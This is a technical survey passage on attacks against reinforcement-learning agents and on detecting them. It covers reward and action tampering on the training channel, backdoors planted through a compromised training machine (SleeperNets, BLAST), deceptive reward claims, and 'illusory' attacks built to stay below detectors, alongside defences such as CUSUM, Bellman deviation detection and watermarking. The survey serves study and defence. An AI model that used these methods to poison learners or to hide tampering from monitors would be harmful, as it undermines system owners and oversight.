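A redesign can still work when the players know about it. A player who knows about a real tax still has to pay it, and so still has a reason to avoid it. Disclosure would defeat a corrupted reward in a robot's data, because the owner cares about the cans that the robot collects and would want it to ignore a false count. It would also defeat a redesign of rock-paper-scissors, where the designer has to misreport who won.

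For games with only a few possible results, Ma and colleagues add a step that draws the best or worst result at random, with probabilities that give the desired average. *The Game Changer Problem* (2026) focuses on controlling equilibria with discrete rewards.

Exact control over the payoffs also lets a designer install randomised equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Both players choose heads half the time in equilibrium. If the designer cuts the prize for matching on tails to 1/3, both choose heads 40% of the time. They choose tails more often because each player's probabilities have to make the other indifferent between heads and tails.

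In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a designer can look for the smallest change to the payoffs that makes a chosen pair of strategies the only equilibrium. Most of the constraints are linear, but the one that rules out other equilibria is harder to handle. The designer can drop that constraint, solve the easier problem, and then perturb the payoffs slightly to make the equilibrium unique.

### Paying players without taxing them

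Some designers can reward players but not penalise them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) call such a designer a mediator in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. The mediator knows the game and a bound on the players' regret, but not their algorithms. It tries to steer the players to an existing equilibrium, such as the better of two ways to coordinate, using payments whose average goes to zero over time.

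In a one-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player nothing for departing from the target. It pays a player that complies

$$\alpha + \mathbb{1}(\text{some other player departs}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small bonus. If the others comply, the player cannot gain by departing, because the target is an equilibrium, and it would also lose the bonus. If someone else departs, the extra payment of 1 makes up for any reward the player might lose by complying. Complying is therefore better by at least $\alpha$ in every case.

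A larger bonus makes players comply sooner but costs more. For $n$ players with regret of at most $R(T)$ each, rescaled to allow for the payments, Zhang and colleagues set

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{4nR(T)}{T}}.$$

The average payment to each player and the "directness gap" are then both at most $2\alpha$. The directness gap is the sum of the differences between how often each outcome occurs and how often it should. With two players and a regret bound of 1,000 over a million rounds, the average payment is at most 0.18 and the players miss the target in at most 9% of rounds. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, halving these bounds takes 16 times as many rounds.

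Zhang and colleagues use a game with a good and a bad equilibrium to prove that no fixed total budget is always enough for the mediator. After an initial period, the players choose the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. Otherwise, they choose actions that require the mediator to pay more than 1/2. A fixed budget runs out after a limited number of such rounds, and the players then return to the bad equilibrium permanently while their regret stays sublinear.

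A mediator that can only pay agents is much less dangerous than an attacker that can also lower their rewards. In the cooperate/defect game, when both agents defect, either could gain 0.4 by cooperating instead. The mediator would have to pay each agent at least 0.4 in every round to prevent this.

Steering is harder in extensive-form games, where players move in turn and may have hidden information, as in poker. If the mediator sees only the moves that players make, it may have to offer very large payments in situations that rarely arise. No constant limit on the payment per round works for every such game. Steering works if the limit can grow like $T^{1/8}$, but the average payment and the directness gap then shrink only like $T^{-1/8}$.

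Newer work relaxes the assumption that the mediator knows what the players want. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the mediator find out by varying the payments and watching how players respond. In one-step games, this takes a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and works whatever no-regret algorithms the players use. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) combines incentives with signals from the mediator.

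*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to extensive-form games in which the mediator sees only the final outcome of each round. During play, the algorithm learns the players' preferences, computes the best equilibrium for the mediator and steers towards it. With high probability, the directness gap shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment like $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. Like the black-box attack on the channel, this algorithm starts without knowing the game. But the mediator recommends actions and commits to its payments, while the attacker depends on secrecy.

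### An opponent who makes only legal moves

An attacker who plays as one of the agents cannot directly change anyone else's actions or rewards, but its moves still affect what the others experience. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tests this with simulated robots that compete in pairs. The victims are already trained and follow fixed policies. The attacker can play against them without limit but cannot inspect their neural networks.

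The attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem because the victim's policy is fixed. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% of the time without standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost its balance without being touched.

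To test whether the blocker's posture was responsible, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary but did worse against normal blockers. The runner's observations were accurate in both cases, but its policy handled the unusual postures badly. Untrained opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result.

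The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over in 88% of its games, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It also did poorly with four-legged robots, whose bodies give an opponent fewer joint positions to manipulate.

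Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. These attacks exploit a policy that no longer changes, so they do not show that an opponent can teach a chosen behaviour to an agent that is still learning.

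### A teammate who shapes what the victim learns

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) move the attack into training. The attacker controls the victim's peer and tries to make a target policy the victim's best response. To avoid suspicion, it also tries to minimise how far the peer's policy departs from its usual behaviour.

Suppose the victim gets 1 if both agents go the same way and 0 otherwise, and the peer normally always goes right. To make the victim prefer left by a margin of 0.1, the peer must go left at least 55% of the time. In the cooperate/defect game, agent 1 can't teach agent 2 to defect, however it behaves, because cooperating is dominant.

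Deciding whether a suitable policy for the peer exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method handles every case unless P = NP. The problem is difficult because the peer's behaviour affects both what the victim earns in a state and how often the victim gets there. Mohammadi and colleagues give conditions under which the attack is possible and bounds on its cost. They also propose two search algorithms, but a failed search does not prove that the victim is safe.

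### Lying about what one wants

A player may also mislead others before making any move. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, study an attacker who spreads false information about its own rewards. The victim knows its own rewards and predicts the attacker's behaviour from what it has heard. In their example, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The victim's reward comes first:

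| | Attacker: left | Attacker: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim: up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Victim: down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows these rewards, it expects the attacker to go left and chooses down, so the attacker gets 0. If the attacker makes the victim believe the attacker prefers right, the victim chooses up. The attacker then goes left and gets 5, and the victim gets 0 instead of 1.

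The attacker can find a good lie in a Markov game by working backwards from the last step. For each action it could pretend to prefer, it calculates the victim's best response and its own best reply to that response, then picks the pretence that gives it the highest payoff. This takes polynomial time and finds the best lie among those that make one policy look strictly dominant. The attacker has to know the victim's rewards, and the victim has to believe the lie and assume that the attacker is rational.

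A victim could limit the damage by ignoring the claim and choosing up or down with equal probability, which would give it 0.5 on average whatever the attacker did. The lie would also have no direct effect on a learner such as V-learning, which uses only its own actions and rewards. If the game were repeated, such a learner would soon learn that choosing up against this attacker gives no reward.

### The kinds of access compared

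| Access | What it changes, and when | What the other agents know | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Actions and rewards, throughout learning | Nothing about the attacker | Almost any target policy at sublinear cost |
| Recorded data | Rewards, once before learning | The data may be noisy | Cheapest edit that makes the target dominant in every plausible game |
| Payoffs | Rewards up or down, each round | Possibly everything | Any target in a one-step game at sublinear cost |
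| Payments | Rewards up only, each round | The payments and any advice | An existing equilibrium, with average payments going to zero |
| Opponent | Its own moves, after the victim's training | The opponent's visible behaviour | None, only experimental results |
| Training peer | Its own policy, during the victim's training | How the peer behaves, but not why | Conditions for success and bounds on cost |
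| False claims | Beliefs about its rewards, before play | Their own rewards and the claim | Best lie of a restricted kind, in polynomial time |

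## Has the threat been shown outside small simulated games?

Liu and Lai tested their attacks on V-learning agents in games with three and eight states. Whether the threat extends further depends partly on whether an intruder could control the channel that carries actions and rewards in a real system, and partly on whether the attacks work against deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of states and actions. Most papers on deep learners assume that the attacker already has access and test only what the attacker can do with it.

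### Who could hold the channel?

Where actions and rewards travel, and so where an attacker could intercept them, depends on where the learning software runs.

If the learning software for a drone or robot runs at a base station, commands go out over a radio link and sensor readings come back, so an intruder on the link could override actions. But the base station would probably calculate the rewards itself from the readings. The intruder could then corrupt rewards only by falsifying readings, and the channel model does not allow false states. If the software runs on board, the actions and rewards may never cross the link.

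Many robots also stop learning before they are deployed. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, describes validating a policy and then freezing it as standard practice in safety-critical systems. An intruder on the communications link could misdirect such a robot but could not change its policy. The paper assumes that an attacker can intercept an agent's actions by hijacking, impersonation or a man-in-the-middle attack. It cites studies of such weaknesses but documents no real intrusion.

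Communication networks may expose rewards more directly. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies an agent that adjusts a transmitter and a reflecting surface to raise data rates. Tashman and Cherkaoui argue that hijacked feedback links and misbehaving nodes make the agent's rewards vulnerable, but they simulate both the network and the attacker.

In industrial control, a network carries commands to machines and readings back from them. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. An attacker can therefore tamper with both commands and feedback, but Stuxnet deceived human operators, not learning agents.

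A training server fits the channel model best. A simulator receives every action and returns every state and reward, so whoever controls it has all the signals the attack needs. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assume that the attacker has broken into the machine where an agent trains. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, describe a user who outsources training to a third-party platform because they lack the skills, simulators or computing power. Encrypting the connection would not protect this user, because the platform's operator is the attacker. Both groups argue that such access is possible, but neither reports a case of it.

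The same reasoning applies to language-model agents that train on remote environment servers. The agent sends a command, and the server runs it and returns the output and perhaps a score. A malicious server could run a different command and report a false score, which is all the access a mixed attack requires. The agent might notice that the output did not match its command unless the server also falsified the output, which goes beyond the channel model. None of the attacks described below was tested on such agents.

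Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the more access an attack assumes, the less plausible it is. The channel model assumes a lot of access, since its attacker reads every signal and changes two of them. But unlike many attacks on deep learners, it does not require the agents' network weights.

### Teaching a deep learner through its rewards

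The closest test of reward corruption on deep learners is by Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker sits between one learner and its environment and has a target policy, but does not know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. At each step it subtracts

$$\Delta \cdot d(a, \pi^\dagger(s))$$

from the reward, where $\Delta$ is the largest penalty and $d$ is the distance between the chosen action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When there are only a few separate actions, $d$ is 0 for the target and 1 for anything else. For continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints, the penalty shrinks steadily as the learner gets closer to the target, much like the graded reward that Liu and Lai suggested for such actions. Xu and Singh also tried a penalty that applied in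 full outside a small neighbourhood of the target, and it worked less well.

They repeated each experiment ten times. Some of the targets were random policies, and others were policies that a good learner had found for the original task:

| Task | Target | Largest penalty | Distance without attack | Distance under attack | Average reward change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | Random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
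| Acrobot | Expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | Expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | Medium | 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The distances are averages over all of training, including early steps before the penalties could have had much effect. In Acrobot, the learner departed from the random target in only 2% of steps. The attack on Walker2d was much less effective, although it changed rewards far more.

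These attacks would be easy to notice if anyone checked the range of the rewards. CartPole normally gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a penalty of 5 lowers the reward to −4. The main theorems for the channel model exclude such rewards. When Xu and Singh made the penalty very small, the learner sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack.

They also tested an attacker that stopped after using up a fixed budget. The learner mostly kept choosing actions close to the target, because it rarely tried the alternatives and so was slow to discover their true rewards. An attacker on the channel may therefore be able to leave before training ends, at least if little training remains.

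Xu and Singh assume that an efficient deep learner will choose nearly optimal actions for most of its training in many environments, instead of relying on a regret bound. They treat their results as support for this assumption. In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added the tests, described earlier, of which deep-learning representations are vulnerable to reward corruption. Tashman and Cherkaoui's attacker tries to worsen the agent's performance, which is a simpler aim than teaching it a chosen policy. The attacker is assumed to know the environment and the learning algorithm. When the agent is doing well, the attacker flips the sign of the reward or scales it down, so that good choices look bad.

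### Hidden behaviour from a compromised training machine

A backdoor is a behaviour that an agent shows only when it observes a particular trigger. The attacker wants the agent to do its normal job well, so that its owner deploys it, but to take an action of the attacker's choice whenever the trigger appears.

The SleeperNets attack waits until the agent has finished an episode, then edits the record before the agent learns from it. It adds the trigger to a small random share of the recorded states. In each of these, it replaces the reward with

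$$\tilde{r}_t = \pm c - \alpha\gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1}).$$

$c$ is positive if the agent took the target action and negative otherwise. $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ is the discounted reward the agent collected in the rest of the episode, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that future reward to cancel. The attacker also adjusts the reward for the preceding step so that the edit doesn't affect how the agent values its earlier choices.

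Reward corruption failed in the three-state game because of the future gain. SleeperNets can cancel that gain by calculating the future reward from the finished episode and subtracting it. This may require very large changes to the reward, and Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't limit the size of these changes.

Researchers attacked agents trained with PPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm, in six simulated tasks that included driving, Atari games and trading bitcoin. The agents took the target action in 100% of states with the trigger. When the trigger was absent, they earned at least 96.5% as much reward as agents trained without an attack. In a highway-merging task, two earlier methods were restricted to changing states and rewards. TrojDRL succeeded in 57.2% of states and BadRL in 0.2%. The results are averages over only three training runs.

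The SleeperNets attacker changes rewards during training without the learner's knowledge, as the channel model assumes. But it targets a single agent, never overrides an action, and falsifies states by adding a trigger that wasn't there when the agent acted.

### Teams of deep learners

Fang and colleagues put a backdoor into one member of a trained team by retraining that agent with altered rewards while keeping its teammates' policies frozen. The trigger is a short sequence of moves by an enemy unit near the agent. For 20 or 40 steps after the trigger appears, the attacker rewards the agent for pushing its teammates towards situations in which they had previously failed, and for making them change their actions.

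In one StarCraft scenario, a team of eight trained with QMIX, a common algorithm for cooperative agents, won 96.8% of its games before the attack. With one agent backdoored, the team won 93.5% of games when the trigger never appeared and 4.6% when it did. Across three scenarios and three algorithms, teams won between 0% and 18.4% of games in which the trigger appeared. The backdoored agent wandered away from the battle and drew some of its teammates into bad positions.

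The attack targets a setting where only one agent learns, so it avoids the hardest part of the multi-agent problem, steering several learners at once. The attacker also uses more access than the channel provides. To calculate the altered reward, the attacker rewinds the simulator and compares what the teammates did with what they would have done if the agent had acted normally. The operator of a training platform could rewind the simulator, but someone on a radio link could not.

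Most other experiments on deep teams test attacks on agents that have finished learning. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues replaced one agent's actions in teams trained with QMIX or MADDPG, another cooperative algorithm. Across three simulated environments, their attacks cut the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%. An intruder must keep interfering to cause this harm, because the agents do not learn to cause it themselves.

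*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines small changes to agents' actions with small changes to their observations. The attacker calculates the most damaging changes using the agents' own neural networks, and so needs full knowledge of those networks. In a simulated chase, the largest effect was on a team of three, whose average reward fell by 9.9%, from 194.7 to 175.4. Random noise of the same size in both actions and observations lowered it to 177.2. Each average comes from 2,500 episodes, and rewards varied by about 90 between episodes, so the 1.8 difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the team is sensitive to disturbance, but not that calculated changes were more harmful than random ones in this case.

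Other recent attacks tamper only with observations, not with actions or rewards. Andam and colleagues make each agent see the same situation slightly differently, so that, for example, teammates disagree about which enemy is weakest. Their attacker learns from as few as 1,000 samples how the agents' observations normally fit together, then changes the observations to break that pattern. The attack reduced performance in many of 22 simulated tasks and worked best when the agents had to cooperate closely. The attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters what one member of a five-unit StarCraft team observes, which lowers the whole team's reward and win rate. The channel model rules out false observations, so it covers neither attack.

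### A rogue robot in a real swarm

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested their attack on ten small physical robots (e-puck2) that had learned in a simulator to gather in one place. They froze the policies of nine robots and let the attacker control the tenth.

The attacker trained its robot in the simulator, with help from a second learning agent that picked the most harmful action for each of the other robots. The attacker's robot earned extra reward for making the others more likely to take those actions. It could not alter the other robots' observations or rewards, or inspect their networks.

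Li and colleagues ran each method ten times on the real robots. Their attack kept the robots further apart than any rival method, and the differences were statistically significant. Photographs of the final positions show that one robot joined the rogue instead of the main group under their attack, and none did under the other methods. In simulation, the attack beat its rivals in 10 of 12 tasks.

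An intruder who overrode one robot's actions at every step could have the same effect as this rogue. The experiment is therefore evidence that control over one agent can disrupt others. However, the other robots were not learning, and nobody tampered with a link.

### The mixed attack on deep teams

Nobody appears to have tested the mixed attack on several deep learners. Andam and colleagues compare seven earlier attacks on cooperative agents, and the only one that targets both actions and rewards is Liu and Lai's own. The deep-learning experiments each cover part of the channel model:

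| Attack | Several agents | Who is learning | Overrides actions | Corrupts rewards | States stay true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel model | Yes | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xu and Singh | No | The agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tashman and Cherkaoui | No | The agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rathbun and colleagues | No | The agent | No | Yes | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | One | No | Yes | Yes, but the attacker moves an enemy unit |
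| Liu and colleagues | Yes | None | Yes, one agent's | No | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | None | Yes, slightly | No | No |
| Andam and colleagues | Yes | None | No | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | None | Controls one agent | No | Yes |

Stronger versions of TrojDRL and BadRL come closer for a single deep learner, because they can override actions as well as change states and rewards. Rathbun and colleagues left these versions out of their comparison, arguing that overriding actions is unnecessary and makes a backdoor attack easier to detect. That argument may not apply to the channel model, where the limits on rewards make overrides necessary.

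An attacker would also have to change the mixed attack to use it on a team of deep reinforcement learning agents. Liu and Lai's attacker gives a reward of 0 only to the agents that depart from the target policy, but QMIX trains the whole team on one shared reward. If the attacker set that reward to 0 whenever any agent departed, two agents that both departed would have no reason to return, since neither could restore the reward alone. The attacker could solve this by multiplying the shared reward by the fraction of agents that complied, so that each agent would raise the reward by complying, whatever the others did.

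That change would not help at steps where the target policy earns nothing, such as when the robot is on its way to the charger. The StarCraft games that Fang and colleagues used have many such steps. The team is rewarded for damaging or killing enemies and for winning, so it earns nothing while its units walk towards the enemy.

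## Could the agents find out that they are being manipulated?

Agents cannot tell from their data alone that they are under attack if the attacker has followed a fixed rule since the first step. Let $G$ be the real game and $\tilde{G}$ the post-attack game, which the agents appear to face. For every possible record $D$ of states, chosen actions and rewards,

$$\Pr(D \mid G \text{ with the attacker}) = \Pr(D \mid \tilde{G} \text{ without an attacker}).$$

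An alarm that uses only $D$ therefore goes off equally often in both cases. If it catches the attack 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of runs when the agents really are playing $\tilde{G}$. Collecting more data doesn't change this. The agents need a reason to rule out $\tilde{G}$, such as outside knowledge of the task or a baseline from before the attack began.

The two probabilities match exactly only if an agent's reward and the next state can be correlated in an honest game. For example, when the attacker changes the robot's "wait" to "search" half the time, its battery drains only on steps when it really searched, and those steps also give higher rewards on average. If the robots know that their environment draws rewards and next states independently, they could detect the override from this correlation. The mixed attack never overrides at random, so it creates no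 such correlation.

However, an observer who knows $G$ could detect any attack that changes what the agents learn. If the agents' data had the same distribution as without an attacker, they would learn the same policies. The attacker therefore has to change what follows at least some of the agents' choices, and the observer can look for this change because they know what should follow.

### How quickly a known baseline reveals an override

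Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, calculate how long detection takes for a single agent that follows a fixed policy. The agent cannot see which action the environment executed. But it knows how the environment normally responds, and it watches for the moment when the responses change. If $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ are the transition probabilities without and with the attack, the average evidence per step is the information rate

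$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{\tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)}\right].$$

If the agent accepts one false alarm every $N$ steps on average, and $N$ is large, its worst-case expected delay in detecting an attack is at least about $\ln N / I$. CUSUM, a standard method, comes close to this limit. It adds up the evidence for an attack, resets the total to zero whenever the total favours normal operation, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

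Russo and Proutiere mainly consider agents that compute their own rewards from the state and the chosen action, so the rewards contain no evidence of the attack. The calculation also works for random rewards that come from the environment. In the earlier one-step example, replacing A with B three times in four cuts the chance that choosing A gives a reward of 1 from 80% to 42.5%. With $N$ = 1,000,000, the agent needs to choose A about 41 times to detect this. If the attacker replaces A only one time in twenty, the agent needs to choose it about 7,300 times.

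Under an efficient attack, the agents rarely depart from the target policy, so they get less evidence of manipulation per step as they learn. An agent that departs once every hundred steps takes about 4,100 steps to make 41 departures.

The attack cost does not measure how visible an attack is. A thousand overrides may go unnoticed if the chosen and executed actions usually have the same result, but a single one can expose the attacker if the chosen action could not have caused what happened, such as a battery draining when the robot chose to wait. Russo and Proutiere therefore limit $I$ directly, instead of limiting how far the executed action may differ from the chosen one.

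### Traces of the mixed attack

Liu and Lai did not test whether agents could detect the mixed attack, which replaces any non-target action with the target action and sets the reward to 0. The tests below are deductions from their published rule and have not been checked by experiment.

When the attacker overrides actions, an agent's own choice no longer affects the next state. In the three-state game, cooperating in $s_1$ normally leads to $s_3$ 90% of the time. If the attacker wants the agents to defect everywhere, cooperating there leads to $s_2$ 90% of the time. An agent that knows the normal probabilities needs very little data to notice the change. If it cooperates in $s_1$ three times, the chance of reaching $s_2$ every time is 0.1% without the attack and 73% with it.

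Detecting manipulation is harder for an agent that knows only that its choices should matter. Even without an attack, agent 1's choice doesn't affect the next state if agent 2 cooperates in $s_1$. Agent 1 could mistake this for an attack unless agent 2 shares what it chose. Checking whether choices affect the next state is also useless in games with a single state.

Where the test does apply, the attacker may be unable to evade it. The attacker could let some departures through and only delete their rewards, but cooperating would then sometimes lead to the better state. In the three-state game, letting through more than 31% of departures would make cooperating the more rewarding choice. Within that limit, cooperating would lead to $s_3$ at most 35% of the time, far below 90%.

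Agents that know their rewards should always be identical can detect manipulation by comparing them. Suppose one agent in the cooperate/defect game chooses to cooperate and the other chooses to defect. The attacker makes both defect, and the environment issues 0.1 to each, but the attacker changes the first agent's reward to 0. One comparison reveals the manipulation if rewards are fixed at these values, but the agents need more rounds if their rewards match only on average. For example, if an uncorrupted reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, a run of 44 zeros has a probability of about 1% without manipulation.

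The agents can make this comparison only over a link that the attacker does not control. The attacker could also make the comparison useless by giving both agents the same reduced reward, 0.05 if only one chose to defect and 0 if neither did. Each agent would still gain 0.05 by defecting.

The zeros themselves may also look odd. Liu and Lai added Gaussian noise to the rewards in their robot simulation, so a genuine reward is almost never exactly 0. A robot with this information could detect the attack from a single zero, unless the attacker also added noise. Zeros would not stand out in a task where genuine rewards are often 0.

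A black-box attacker is easier to detect because it gives every agent a reward of 1 at every step while it explores, and 0 for departures afterwards. If the agents know that rewards are either 0 or 1 and that no action's average reward exceeds 0.9, then the probability of seeing 132 ones in a row without an attack is below one in a million.

Agents without that knowledge could still notice the sudden drop. They need to know that the rules of the game stay fixed, and to see one another's choices to rule out a change in a partner's behaviour. The attacker might avoid both signs by giving random rewards while it explores, but Liu and Lai analyse only the constant reward.

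Once exploration is over, an agent that has settled on the target policy would have to deviate from it deliberately to get any more evidence of manipulation.

### Bellman Deviation Detection

Rani and Franceschetti developed a detection method for an agent that has already learned from clean data. Their attacker differs from the one in the channel model. It first eavesdrops on a single agent to learn how the environment behaves. It then takes control of the real system and steers it towards disaster, while sending the agent false states that look plausible because they fit what the attacker has learned.

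The method relies on the Bellman equation, the formula that links an action's Q-value to the value of the next state. It works as follows:

1. Before the attack, the agent learns a Q-function $\hat{Q}$ and a bound $\epsilon$ on its error in any state and action.
2. After each later step, it computes the prediction error $d = \hat{Q}(s,a) - r - \gamma\hat{V}(s')$. Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
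3. It averages these errors separately for each state-action pair and ignores pairs that it has rarely visited.
4. It raises an alarm if any average is above $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ or below $-(1+\gamma)\epsilon$.

With enough visits, averaging removes the effect of random rewards and transitions. Without an attack, only the agent's own mistakes remain, up to $\epsilon$ from $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ and up to $\gamma\epsilon$ from $\hat{V}(s')$. An attack adds a further error, called the drift, because the attacker's model of the environment is imperfect. If $\hat{P}$ is that model and $V^*$ the true optimal value function, the drift for a state-action pair is

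$$\Phi(s,a) = \left|\sum_{s'}\left(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right)\left(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right)\right|.$$

The agent's mistakes may cancel part of the drift. To guarantee an alarm, the smallest drift over all pairs must satisfy the information-advantage condition:

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the alarm threshold is 0.095 and the drift must exceed 0.19. If the smallest drift is only 0.1, the agent must keep learning until its error bound falls below about 0.026. The condition uses the smallest drift because the agent's policy may visit only pairs that the attacker has modelled well. If the agent visits other pairs, a large drift in one of them is enough.

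The method also detects attacks that begin late or come and go, but intermittent attacks are harder to catch. If the attacker spoofs only a quarter of the steps, the average drift falls to a quarter, so the drift during those steps must exceed 0.76 instead of 0.19 to be detected.

Rani and Franceschetti then compare the learning times of the attacker and the agent. The attacker's best approach is to count how often each transition occurs, which makes its error shrink like $1/\sqrt{t_b}$ after $t_b$ steps. The agent's error has to shrink at the same rate, so its learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. The ratio depends on $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 for $\gamma = 0.4$ and 3,610 for $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives more weight to future rewards, may therefore need to learn about 400 times as long as one with $\gamma = 0.4$.

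They tested this with a random walk over 11 positions and $\gamma = 0.4$, running 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was nearly straight, as predicted. They also claim that no detection method can avoid this linear growth. But in their proof, they assume that every method must meet the information-advantage condition, which they derive only for their own method.

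The same averages should also reveal the channel attacker if an agent has a clean baseline. In the example with actions A and B, the agent's clean estimate for A is 0.8, but its average reward under the attacker's overrides and zero rewards is 0.2, so the average prediction error is 0.6. This exceeds the threshold, which is just $\epsilon$, or 0.05, because a one-step game has no next state.

When several agents are learning, a change in one agent's policy can set off the same alarm without any tampering. If one agent in the cooperate/defect game starts to defect, the other's prediction error for cooperating jumps to 0.5. The agents would need baselines for joint actions, or some way to account for one another's learning.

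### Attacks designed to look normal

An attacker that can falsify observations may be able to hide even from an agent that knows the true environment. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study such attacks on a victim that has finished learning and has no separate reward signal to check. The attacker minimises the victim's true reward subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \kappa,$$

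where $\rho$ is the distribution of the victim's observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack. The KL divergence measures the average evidence that distinguishes the two, much like the information rate above. If $\kappa = 0$, the attack is perfectly illusory, and no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

In a one-step example, the environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim must pick the right action for the state, and its expected reward without an attack is 1. An attacker that always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 twice as often as it would without an attack. A perfectly illusory attacker reports the wrong state every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. The victim still sees state 1 a third of the time,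 but its expected reward falls to 1/6.

In longer tasks, the attacker can invent a starting state and simulate how the environment would normally respond to each of the victim's actions, so that the victim observes a fabricated but consistent episode.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks, with a small $\kappa$ instead of zero, in four simulated control tasks. Their detector, which had a false alarm rate of 3%, caught older attacks nearly every time but illusory ones only rarely. But they set $\kappa$ to suit the detector's sensitivity in each task, so a better detector might catch more illusory attacks. They also showed videos of two tasks to ten people, who usually spotted the older attacks but could not reliably tell illusory attacks from normal operation. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

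The channel attacker cannot hide in this way because the agents receive the true states. Its overrides have an information rate of zero only if they leave the probability of every next state unchanged. To stay completely hidden from agents that know the real game, the attacker would therefore have to give up its influence over which states they reach.

### Random probes

An agent can also look for manipulation by adding random changes to its actions and checking that the environment responds. Control engineers call this watermarking. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) uses it to detect sensors that report false readings. The Stuxnet worm produced such readings by recording 21 seconds of normal sensor data and replaying it in a loop during each attack.

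Their simplest example is a system whose state follows

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_{t+1},$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's action and $w_{t+1}$ is random noise. A malicious sensor that knows the control rule can work out each action from its own false reports. It can therefore simulate a fictional system with noise of its own, and the controller has no way to tell.

The controller can prevent this by adding a secret random number $e_t$ to each action. It then predicts each new reading in two ways, with and without the effect of $e_t$. Suppose $b = 1$, the noise has variance 1 and the probe has variance 0.25. If the readings are honest, the prediction errors have variance 1 when the controller accounts for the probe and 1.25 when it does not. A simulated system doesn't respond to the probe, and no amount of independent fake noise satisfies both tests:

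| Variance of the fake noise | Error variance with the probe (should be 1) | Error variance without the probe (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a sensor can pass both tests indefinitely only if the average squared size of its distortions goes to zero. This limit protects the long-run performance of a stable control system, but it does not protect a learner. An efficient attack interferes in a vanishing share of steps, so a test that averages over all steps could miss it. A learner would need a separate test for each action in each state, as in Bellman Deviation Detection.

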